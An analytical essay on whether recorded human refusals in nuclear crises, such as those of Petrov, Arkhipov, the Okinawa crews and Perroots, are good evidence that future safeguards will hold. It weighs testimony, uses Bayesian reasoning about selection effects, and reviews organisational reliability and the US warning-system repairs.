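# Are past human refusals good evidence that future safeguards will hold?

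## The recorded refusals and what people infer from them

Stanislav Petrov (1939–2017) was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was commanding Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker near Moscow from which officers watched American missile fields by satellite. That night the warning system showed five missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. Petrov could not be sure that the alarm was false, but he told his superiors that it was, and he was right.

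Petrov is the best known of several people whom journalists and historians credit with preventing a nuclear disaster by declining to act. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov by most accounts helped talk a submarine captain out of using a nuclear torpedo. That same weekend, an American missile crew on Okinawa received a coded order to launch and did not carry it out, if one of its members remembers correctly. And in November 1983 Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert when Soviet air units raised theirs.

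Some people find the record of refusals reassuring about the future because the safeguards held every time, while others attribute it to luck. A third group thinks the record shows almost nothing, because a large enough catastrophe would have left no one to look back on it (the "anthropic shadow"). Critics of this view reply that survival is evidence like any other. All sides rely on the same few stories, which are less settled than the popular versions suggest.

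### From a record of refusals to a forecast

The reassuring argument runs as follows:

1. On several occasions since 1945 an alarm, an order or a procedure mistakenly called for dangerous action.
2. Each time, somebody refused.
3. Because somebody refused, no disaster followed.
4. Safeguards therefore tend to hold when something challenges them.
5. So they will probably hold next time.

Here, a safeguard is anything meant to stop an error from becoming a disaster, whether a person, a rule or a device. A challenge is an occasion that tests a safeguard. A refusal is a person's decision not to act on an alarm, order or procedure that called for dangerous action. A near miss is a challenge that could have ended in disaster but did not. The quantity of interest is the hold probability, r, which is the chance that the safeguard works when challenged.

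Evidence bears on r through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a change of opinion:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst considers only two possibilities, which she thinks are equally likely: safeguards are strong, with r = 0.95, or they are no better than a coin toss, with r = 0.5. She then learns of one challenge in which the safeguard held. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so her odds that safeguards are strong rise from 1 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%. If safeguards held in four independent challenges in total, her odds would be multiplied by 1.9 four times, giving about 13 to 1, or 93%.

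This treats the four cases as a fair sample of all challenges. But suppose failures never reach the analyst, perhaps because the armed services hide them or because a failure would have killed the people who keep the records. Then every case on her list would be a success whatever the value of r, so the absence of failures has a likelihood ratio of 1 and by itself should leave her at even odds. This kind of distortion, which arises because some cases are more likely than others to reach the observer, is called a selection effect. One of the main disagreements is over how strong it is in the nuclear record.

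The sum also assumes that each case happened roughly as told, that it was a real challenge, and that the refusal changed the outcome. Historians have examined these assumptions for each of the famous cases, and their findings differ considerably from case to case.

### Petrov's report

The satellite system at Serpukhov-15 was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". It had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. Petrov was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time adjusting the software and took regular twelve-hour shifts in the bunker to stay familiar with it.

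Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "launch". One of the nine satellites had signalled a missile rising from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and signals of four more followed. The computer rated the warning's reliability as high, according to Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, and the panel then displayed a missile attack warning. The alerts went automatically to the Soviet General Staff. Petrov had about ten minutes to give his own judgement.

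He later gave two reasons for his decision. He had been told in briefings that an American first strike would be massive, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. Ground-based radars, which detect missiles once they come over the horizon, also showed nothing. He described the decision as partly an educated guess. Investigators later traced the alarm to a single satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as missile launches.

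Retellings differ on what Petrov did next. In *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, Sweeney (2022) says he decided not to notify his superiors at all. Korducki says he called his commanders and reported a false alarm, and Petrov told the TASS news agency that he rang the command two minutes later to say that the computer had failed. The second version is more credible. It also makes better sense of the episode, because silence would not have stopped the alarm, which was going up the chain automatically. By calling, Petrov could give his commanders an officer's judgement alongside the machine's alarm.

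Sceptics question both Petrov's testimony and the importance of what he did. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (PIR Center, 2020), written by a graduate of the Russian think tank's internship programme, compares Petrov's interviews and finds that several details kept changing, including whether he could use what the operators at the visual monitors saw, whether the bunker contained a red button, and why he left the army. The article relies on letters from Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who wrote that the satellites were still in trial operation and were not yet part of the control loop. On this account, Petrov's duty was to pass the signal to the main warning centre, where other officers would check it against other sensors, and he had no influence on any launch. The article is a polemic against Western coverage, and Lata was writing thirty-seven years after the event, so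 neither deserves much trust on the finer points. But a much less partisan expert agrees with them about Petrov's place in the chain of command.

Pavel Podvig, a senior researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, accepts Petrov's account of the night and admires his conduct, but disputes that it averted a war. He set out the argument in 2022 and gave Korducki a shorter version. At least three levels of assessment stood above the satellite bunker: the command centre of the early-warning army, that of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff. Officers at those levels often dealt with false alarms and had procedures for verifying them. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised this alarm as false.

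Podvig also argues that Soviet leaders would not have launched on an alarm alone, even if they had believed it. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki. Many retellings assume that the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles on the basis of sensor data while the enemy's were still in the air. According to Podvig, Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s they were moving towards launching while under attack, but that option also assumed that some warheads had already landed. If leaders had believed an alarm, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which enables the system to transmit a launch order. They would not have given the order itself until there were nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

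Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, took the opposite view. Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009) quotes his remark that the episode was the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war. He thought that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their own officers had told them an attack was under way.

Podvig argues from the design of the Soviet command system, and Blair from what frightened leaders do when time is short. Podvig's case is better supported, because the design is evident in equipment, procedures and decades of planning, whereas Blair has to guess at a state of mind. But a design only shows what the planners intended, and Podvig grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. The General Staff received the raw alarm automatically and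 did nothing drastic, but Petrov called within minutes, so their restraint is little evidence of what they would have done without his call.

This casts doubt on the reassuring argument's claim that the refusal was the reason no disaster followed. If Podvig is right, the night tested the first of several barriers, and the later ones were never fully tested. That is partly comforting, because there were more barriers between the alarm and a war than in the legend. But it also means that the case gives almost no information about how good those later barriers were.

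The case is awkward evidence even about the first barrier. Sweeney reports that Petrov told the BBC in 2013 he was still convinced any of his fellow officers would have reported a real attack. If so, the probability that "the officer on duty at Serpukhov-15" would hold as a barrier was low, and the Soviet Union happened to have the right man on shift. This is only his opinion, as he was hardly a neutral judge of his colleagues and none of them ever faced the same situation, but he knew both the job and the people who did it.

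### Arkhipov and the torpedo on B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear-armed torpedo. American ships and aircraft hunted them and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, they cornered the submarine B-59. Its captain was Valentin Savitsky, and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard.

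Most retellings go back to Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept team. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes almost flat batteries, compartments at 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, and so much carbon dioxide that men on duty were fainting. The explosions went on for about four hours and felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody beat on it with a sledgehammer. After one especially strong blast, Savitsky, who had been unable to reach the General Staff by radio, lost his temper. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started up above and that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. Orlov says Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

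In the popular version, this was a vote in which three officers had to agree, two did, and Arkhipov refused. *Did You Know?* (2020), in The National Interest, adds that the agreement of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov was aboard by coincidence. Orlov's testimony describes a furious captain who talked to two colleagues and changed his mind, with no mention of a vote or a veto.

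Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, drew on a broader range of interviews and Russian publications. She concluded that bad communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes on more than one occasion, and that the American forces were unaware of the threat. In October 2022 the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute at George Washington University, published an English translation of the only public account Arkhipov ever gave, a 1997 talk in Moscow. Unlike earlier accounts, it places the crucial moment after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower with Arkhipov and met searchlights, aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, bursts of cannon fire and destroyers cutting across the bow. He was blinded and could not make out what was happening. Arkhipov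 said that a commander in that position could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it.

Arkhipov did not say that this happened. He used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline, and he left out his own part, saying only that after a couple of minutes the situation "became clear". Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, described Arkhipov's part in a 2012 interview. He said that Savitsky believed the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but could not get down the narrow stairway at once because the signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. According to Ketov, Arkhipov was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down. In this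 version the command never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, whereas in Orlov's version Savitsky gave it to him in person.

The two main accounts disagree on whether the boat was submerged or on the surface, and on how far the order got. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was not on B-59. Two other crew members, who were not on the tower either, have confirmed that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the torpedo. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident, and according to the Archive, they tried to suppress the story for almost forty years. The Archive also calls Orlov's depiction of the order "controversial".

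Even so, several men who served on these submarines, and who had reasons to stay silent, agree that an exhausted captain called for his nuclear weapon and then did not use it. Arkhipov probably played a part in that, though the evidence is second-hand. The formal refusal in the popular story is hard to find in any first-hand source.

This affects what we can infer from B-59 about the next crisis. A navy can require three officers to consent on every ship, but it would find it much harder to arrange for a level-headed senior officer to be on the tower while a signalman blocks the stairs. If Ketov's version is true, an accidental blockage on the stairs helped prevent a launch that night.

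### The missile crews on Okinawa

*U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), a March 2015 report for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, presents the recollections of John Bordne. As a young airman in 1962, Bordne maintained the guidance systems of Mace B nuclear-armed cruise missiles, which had a range of some 2,200 kilometres. Okinawa had four Mace sites with eight missiles each. Bordne says that before dawn on 28 October the operations centre at Kadena Air Base sent all four sites a coded order to launch, and that the codes matched those his crew held at each of the three steps of the check.

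The launch officer, Captain William Bassett, still had doubts. Only one of the crew's four missiles had a target in Russia, and nobody could see why the United States should attack other countries over Cuba. The alert level was DEFCON 2, one step short of war, but a launch order should have come only at DEFCON 1. Bassett halted the procedure. In a fuller version, which Bordne gave to a panel at the United Nations that October, a lieutenant at another launch centre was going ahead with the launch, and Bassett sent two airmen with pistols to shoot anyone there who tried. Bordne suggested that the major at Kadena might have made a mistake. Bassett asked the major to confirm or withdraw the order, and within seconds a nervous voice told them to stand down.

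If this is true, it is the purest refusal on record. The crew had a direct order and matching codes, and the captain refused because he thought the order made no sense. But *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near-launch*, an article in the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, cast serious doubt on the story. Six airmen who had served at the Okinawa sites during the crisis disputed it. One of them, Gene Stirewalt, belonged to the team that checked the crews' work, and said his team would have been heavily involved in investigating any such event. The Air Force's historians found no record of it. Kyodo had reported that a second, anonymous crew member confirmed the order. When Stars and Stripes tracked him down, he said he had been in the power room at the time and had known nothing about a launch order until Bordne told him of it, six to twelve months before the interview.

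George Mindling, a former Mace technician, raises further objections in *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025), which he wrote in January 2016. He had heard Bordne's story some years earlier while writing a history of the missiles, but left it out because he could not corroborate it. He found no evidence that the Pacific air forces ever went to DEFCON 2, and noted that the Mace crews were on constant alert whatever the DEFCON level, which removes one of Bassett's supposed grounds for doubt. A former launch officer told him that crews had no launch keys and did not know their targets, which removes the other. Mindling also noticed that the story had grown, since the version he first heard did not include the armed airmen.

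Mindling's own evidence has gaps. He served in Germany, and the launch officer he consulted arrived at Kadena only in 1965, by which time procedures could have changed. Mindling concedes that something unusual may have happened on that shift, but thinks that memory distorted the story over the next fifty years.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who wrote a standard work on American nuclear accidents, told Stars and Stripes that a mention of the incident in the squadron's history would strongly confirm it, but that its absence would not strongly disconfirm it, since embarrassing events sometimes get covered up. A written entry would be far more probable if the event happened than if it did not, while an empty file is fairly probable either way, so the missing records count only mildly against Bordne. The testimony of his comrades, above all the supposed second witness, is stronger evidence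 against him, and the case is now too weak to support any argument. In the worked example above, removing one of the four cases lowers the odds on strong safeguards from about 13 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

### Perroots and the alert that stayed where it was

Six weeks after Petrov's night, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Perroots was the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, based at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, a memorandum he wrote as he left the service, Perroots (1989) called the setting of the exercise relatively benign. During the exercise, his staff learned that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether real American forces should raise their readiness. Perroots said they should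 watch carefully but the evidence did not justify raising readiness.

Two years later the memorandum was still secret, so the National Security Archive could not yet have written *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). The memorandum did set off an inquiry at the time.

 The State Department published the text only in February 2021.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board carried out the inquiry and reported it in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). Its members read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. They concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". They found that the officers in charge had lowered the risk by doing nothing, but had "acted correctly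 out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them what the changes in Soviet thinking might mean. The board called Perroots's advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Jones, Blanton and Harper made that phrase widely known when they published the report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). Perroots was uneasy about his advice too. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes a passage in which he was unsure how he would have acted had he known then what he found out later.

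That admission makes the case weak evidence of how well-informed people behave. Perroots knew that the Soviet activity was unusual, but he thought it was probably a reaction to the exercise and, with no guidance on what else it might mean, held back. An officer in his position would probably have done the same whether or not well-informed officers tend to hold back, so the likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. The case also fits the definition of a refusal only loosely, since Perroots faced no order or alarm that demanded action, only a question from his commander.

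There may also have been little danger to avert. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) draws on the archives of the former Warsaw Pact. East German staff knew the script of the exercise beforehand and described its nuclear phase as a training objective. The Czechoslovak intelligence report covered Able Archer in little more than a page. Soviet generals said in later interviews that nobody had expected an attack, and one explained that they were listening to NATO's nuclear release communications and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles also points out that a country expecting nuclear war would have little reason to alert only some of its air units.

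The board had none of this material. It worked without original Soviet documents or interviews with Soviet officials (The World, 2015). But Miles's sources do not refute all the evidence on the other side. Jones and colleagues cite the board's findings that Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons from storage to their units by helicopter and suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. Intercepts described in the Archive's 2021 release indicate that the alert of one Soviet air army included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, whereas Miles holds that the evidence does not show live weapons loaded on aircraft. CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* calls the episode worrisome.

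Both bodies of evidence can be largely right. Staffs in East Berlin and Prague may have been calm while certain air units prepared for the worst. Neither settles what would have happened if the Americans had begun to ready their own forces, which is the question Perroots raised. The documents needed to narrow down the answer are not getting easier to find. After an appeals court in 2024 upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum, the State Department republished its history without 15 pages on Able Archer, according to the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*, which reprints them. Miles remarks that there are so few nuclear crises that a new understanding of one changes how we understand them all.

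### Alarms that staff assessed as false

Lists of near misses usually also include cases in which nobody refused anything. On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live warning system, and computers at several American headquarters showed a huge Soviet strike, which Sweeney puts at 2,200 missiles. One of these headquarters was NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Crews prepared nuclear bombers for take-off while officers checked the radars and satellites. These showed no attack, and the alert ended.

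A similar case occurred on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a rocket climbing off the Norwegian coast and Russia went on high alert. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin. Officers tracked the rocket and concluded within minutes that it was not heading for Russia.

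In both cases, procedure required officers to check a second source of data, and the check gave the right answer. These were challenges, and quite possibly near misses, but the safeguard that held was the second source and the rule that made officers consult it. Nobody had to disobey an instruction. Counting such cases as refusals makes human defiance look more common and more dependable than the evidence allows.

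According to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), American warning centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 conference calls a year in 1979 and 1980 to assess possible missile launches, and judged that fewer than 100 a year involved a potential threat to North America. A real physical signal prompted every one of those calls. Errors in which a computer or a piece of communications equipment sent out false information happened two or three times a year, but nobody recorded them before June 1980, so their absence from the early record is a selection effect.

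Petrov's case is near the border between assessment and refusal. Lata describes him as one link in a routine of checking. His case counts as a refusal because the system had signalled an attack with high reliability, and he reported that there was none before anyone could confirm that he was right.

| Case | What the person refused | What stood behind the refusal | How good the testimony is |
|---|---|---|---|
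| Petrov, 1983 | To report a satellite alarm as a real attack | Higher warning centres and the General Staff; on Podvig's reading, also a policy of waiting for detonations | Good on the decision, though details vary between interviews; its consequences are in dispute |
| Arkhipov, 1962 | To go along with the captain's call for a dive and the nuclear torpedo | The torpedo officer, whom the order may never have reached | Fair: several submariners agree on the captain's order, but no eyewitness described Arkhipov's part |
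| Okinawa crew, 1962 | To carry out a coded launch order | Unclear; in Bordne's story another crew was going ahead | Poor: one witness, no document, and denials from men who served there |
| Perroots, 1983 | To recommend a higher alert in answer to a Soviet one | His commander's decision, and the leaders on both sides | Good on the advice, which his own memorandum and an official inquiry record; the danger is in dispute |

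## The view that the record is reassuring

The corrections to the famous stories can be reassuring. If Podvig is right about the Soviet command system, Petrov was far from any launch order, and if Miles is right about Able Archer, Perroots had little to avert. In *“On the brink”—really?*, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined 37 known episodes since 1945, twelve of them technical incidents and the rest alleged nuclear crises, and asked how near each had come to the use of a nuclear weapon. His answers ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible and careful, so we do not need luck to explain why nobody has used one since Nagasaki.

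The historian Francis Gavin similarly suggests in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

Tertrais improves on the usual retellings by looking at dull cases as well as dramatic ones. But nobody can observe how close an incident came to disaster. An incident counts as distant if several more things would have had to go wrong, and the reviewer has to estimate how likely each was. That takes detailed knowledge of how the forces worked, and Podvig (2025) insists on judging Soviet accidents against the doctrine and command procedures of the time. The list is also incomplete, because secrecy biases which cases are known, as the political scientist Andrew Bennett points out, and there were presumably more close calls than the public record shows.

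### The layers behind the first judgement

The layers are easiest to count in the American warning system. In June 1980, equipment at NORAD twice sent false reports of a Soviet attack, and Senators Hart and Goldwater of the Armed Services Committee investigated. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes successive levels of conference calls, each involving more senior people. The number of calls fell sharply from one level to the next.

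| Type of conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | The same | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | Also the President | 0 |

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The SAC duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, while the display cleared and then showed more missiles, this time launched from land. Soon the Pentagon's command post was receiving warnings too.

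Within minutes every command post had decided that the data were false. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and they differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Engineers later blamed a faulty circuit, which had put the digit 2 at random into a message that should have contained only zeros.

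Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. They wrote that the electronics had failed, but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, went further. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he wrote to President Jimmy Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

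The numbers support the senators better than they support Brown. Officers at the lower levels handled thousands of signals, 147 of them possible threats, and passed very few upwards. That is a substantial record of sorting harmless signals from threatening ones, though most of the signals were never alarming enough to be a real challenge. There is no such record for the top level, because a President and his advisers have never met in a missile attack conference, so the figures can't be used to judge how well they would assess a warning that had passed every earlier check.

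An alarm could also come close to reaching the President without a missile attack conference. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recounted that a military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the President when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to the false alarm of 9 November 1979. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says that NORAD officials took only three minutes to recognise and correct that day's error. But in Gates's account, the President would have had only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

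Hart and Goldwater had the opposite worry, that the controllers who recognised bad data might not have recognised a real attack that arrived in the middle of it. Officers who dismissed every alarm would have a perfect record against false ones. So a run of correctly rejected alarms doesn't by itself show that officers were using good judgement rather than disbelieving alarms out of habit.

### Why the two comforts compete

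People who find the record reassuring often argue that the danger was small because other barriers stood behind the person who refused. They also argue that people can be relied on in an emergency, and cite Petrov and Arkhipov as men who saved the world. Each claim is reasonable, but they weaken each other when applied to the same incident, because the more likely the other barriers were to prevent disaster, the less the outcome depended on the refusal.

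Let q be the probability that every later barrier would have failed if the person had gone along with the alarm or order. As before, r is the probability that this person refuses. Then:

- the danger before the person decides is (1 − r) × q;
- the danger if the person goes along is q;
- the danger if the person refuses is zero, at least from this alarm or order.

The refusal therefore removes a danger of size q. Suppose that r is 0.5. If q is 0.01, the incident carried a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, and without the refusal the chance would have been only 1 in 100. If q is 0.5, the refusal mattered a great deal, but the incident carried a 1 in 4 chance of disaster, which is terrifying. The claim that "we were never close" conflicts with the claim that "one man saved us", because the first needs a small q and the second needs a large one.

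Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, holds that individuals, often disobeying protocol, have "saved the day" on several occasions, and it concludes that the world has been lucky. Tertrais's more reassuring view requires that these individuals mattered less. He thinks Petrov deserves praise for good judgement under pressure, but that the world would very probably have survived without him.

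When q is small, the absence of a disaster is also weak evidence about the person at the first barrier. The analyst from the first section is deciding whether that person's r is 0.95 or 0.5, and here she knows only that no disaster followed. If q is 0.01, the probability of no disaster is 0.9995 in the first case and 0.995 in the second. The likelihood ratio is about 1.005, so she has learned almost nothing about the person. She would need to know that the person refused, and that she would also have heard about it if the person had gone along.

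Two points soften the conflict. First, a refusal may have averted something less than war. Chatham House, in a separate study of nuclear decisions, suggests that Petrov's report may have headed off only a preliminary command. In that case his refusal averted a lesser danger, and the barriers against war were still in place. Second, the value of q varies between incidents. It was probably low at Serpukhov-15, where three levels of command stood above the bunker, and higher on B-59, where the captain could not reach Moscow. A defender of the record can consistently say that barriers made Petrov's night fairly safe and that human judgement made the submarine safe. But the case for human judgement then rests largely on B-59, where the testimony about Arkhipov's part is second-hand.

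A better reply is that the later barriers also consisted of people. If the officer at the bottom can recognise a false alarm, his superiors, who come from the same service and have more information, probably can too. His refusal would then be some evidence that q was small. I think this is right, but one can't fairly infer more than this from a single refusal. People who share training and information can also share mistakes. Blair described how this might happen at NORAD, which in his account gave roughly equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and treated positive indications from any two as enough for a high-confidence warning. The barriers would then be weakest during a tense crisis, when they matter most, because intelligence would already point towards an attack and a single faulty sensor could supply the second indication.

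### Whether the reluctance is widely shared

Petrov, Arkhipov and Perroots did different jobs, had different training and did not all serve the same state. If few people would hold back in such situations, finding three of them in such different posts would be surprising, so perhaps most people would hold back.

A shared reluctance may come from what the political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo, the widespread sense that using nuclear weapons is off-limits. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that cites her 2007 book, adds that breaking the taboo would have consequences beyond the destruction the weapons caused. If officers on both sides absorbed this attitude, their restraint would depend less on individual character and be more likely to recur.

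How long restraint lasts depends on why people hold back. An essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences distinguishes prudent behaviour from rule-following. A leader who abstains because he fears the consequences of nuclear use may change his mind if those consequences change, whereas one who regards it as forbidden should be steadier. American policy only partly supports the idea of a firm rule. Weiner (2023) notes that respect for proportionality and for noncombatants has become part of US nuclear strategy, but that no president has agreed to limit nuclear use to self-defence.

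Survey experiments also suggest that the nuclear taboo is weaker among the public than the record of non-use implies. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about a planned strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory, and varied how well nuclear and conventional weapons would work. Support for the nuclear option rose as its military advantage grew. The respondents were members of the public, not officers in charge of weapons, so the study does not show what a launch crew would do. But its results make it harder to treat non-use as proof of a deep, general aversion.

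The taboo against using nuclear weapons does not explain the recorded refusals well. Petrov had to decide whether an attack was real, not whether to use a weapon, and an officer could abhor nuclear weapons and still report what his screen showed. Petrov and Perroots both explained their decisions by the evidence they had, and neither appealed to a prohibition. Of the reasonably well-attested cases, only B-59 came close to a decision to use a nuclear weapon, and Arkhipov never publicly explained his motives.

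The variety of the refusers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lottery winners come from every region and occupation, but winning is still rare. A list of refusers leaves out the people in similar positions who did not refuse, so it can't show how common refusal is. Savitsky had the same naval background as Arkhipov and was in the same danger on the same boat, but by several accounts he called for the torpedo.

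### Organisations designed to catch errors

If individual character is too uncertain a basis for confidence, organisation may be a better one. By the 1980s many scholars had concluded that nearly all organisations doing complex and dangerous work would eventually fail spectacularly. They thought this especially likely if the work was tightly coupled, meaning that each step followed the last so quickly that there was little time to stop an error from spreading. Researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that did such work with remarkably few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers, among others, and their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

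In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) considered flight operations on aircraft carriers the most extreme activity their group had studied, with the sharpest conflict between safety and efficiency. Nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. The crew split the work among small specialised groups, which had to keep in constant touch.

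Rochlin and colleagues found the daily work of an aircraft carrier surprisingly flexible. They had expected it to be run by the book, and on paper it had a steep hierarchy, with far stronger means of enforcing orders than any civilian firm. Yet even the most junior sailor on deck was allowed and expected to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers might review the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for an honest mistake. The wider theory attributes reliability to high technical skill, stable processes, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems.

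Of these features, the power to stop operations is the most relevant to refusals. It makes refusal an ordinary duty that anyone on shift can perform, so the organisation does not have to rely on the right person being there. This addresses Petrov's worry that his colleagues would have reported the alarm as a real attack.

The theory has limits even for the kinds of organisations it was developed to explain. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later academic book, cautions that the original researchers studied particular units, such as flight operations, which may not have been representative of the organisations around them. It also shows how drills can outlive their purpose. In one gun drill, nobody could explain a puzzling step to an inspecting officer until a First World War veteran recognised that the man performing it was holding the horses. The researchers also chose organisations for their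 good safety records and then looked for what those organisations had in common. To show that these features prevent accidents, they would also need to check how often organisations with the same features have failed.

Carrier crews also launch and recover aircraft constantly, so they see their mistakes and can correct them, an advantage that nuclear crews lack. The officers who ran NORAD's missile display conferences had a similar advantage, with thousands of signals to assess. Leaders deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons have only exercises to learn from. High-reliability theory therefore gives more reason to trust the officers who assess warnings than the leaders who decide whether to launch.

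The warning organisations of the time resembled a good flight deck in some ways. NORAD's satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor and its radars tracked the missile itself, so the same natural event was unlikely to fool both. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that after the 1979 alarm, NORAD held a four-month board inquiry, which it compared to an aircraft accident investigation. But Hart and Goldwater found that responsibility for the system was split among several Air Force commands. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack, which left him little room for judgement. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained at the time of a "complacency" about false alerts.

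The Soviet response to Petrov was even less like the carriers' response. According to Russia Matters, he told interviewers that his commander praised him at first, but investigators then pressed him hard for failing to write up his log during the alarm. He thought an official reward would have obliged someone to take the blame for the faulty system. A junior officer watching this would not have learned that speaking up was safe.

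### Repairs after the false alarms

Even an organisation that handles its failures badly can fix the fault, and both superpowers did. After Petrov's alarm, Soviet programmers rewrote the warning software to filter out misleading signals better. The American repairs are on public record in much more detail, thanks to Hart and Goldwater and to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

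NORAD responded to the alarm of November 1979 by setting up a separate test centre for $16 million, so that programmers no longer had to test software on the missile warning system. The purchase approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

The June 1980 alarms exposed a worse design flaw. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. One faulty component could therefore turn a line check into a false attack warning, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. Engineers replaced the test message with one that contained no missile numbers. They added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, and a display that showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving. SAC also began requiring its duty officer,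 under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

These are good repairs. They dealt with both the small fault and the design that let it grow, and the new instruction gave the duty officer a reason and a method for doubting the alarm. GAO judged that they should prevent the same types of alarm from recurring. The old record may therefore make today's system look more dangerous than it is, since some of the listed failures can no longer happen in the same way.

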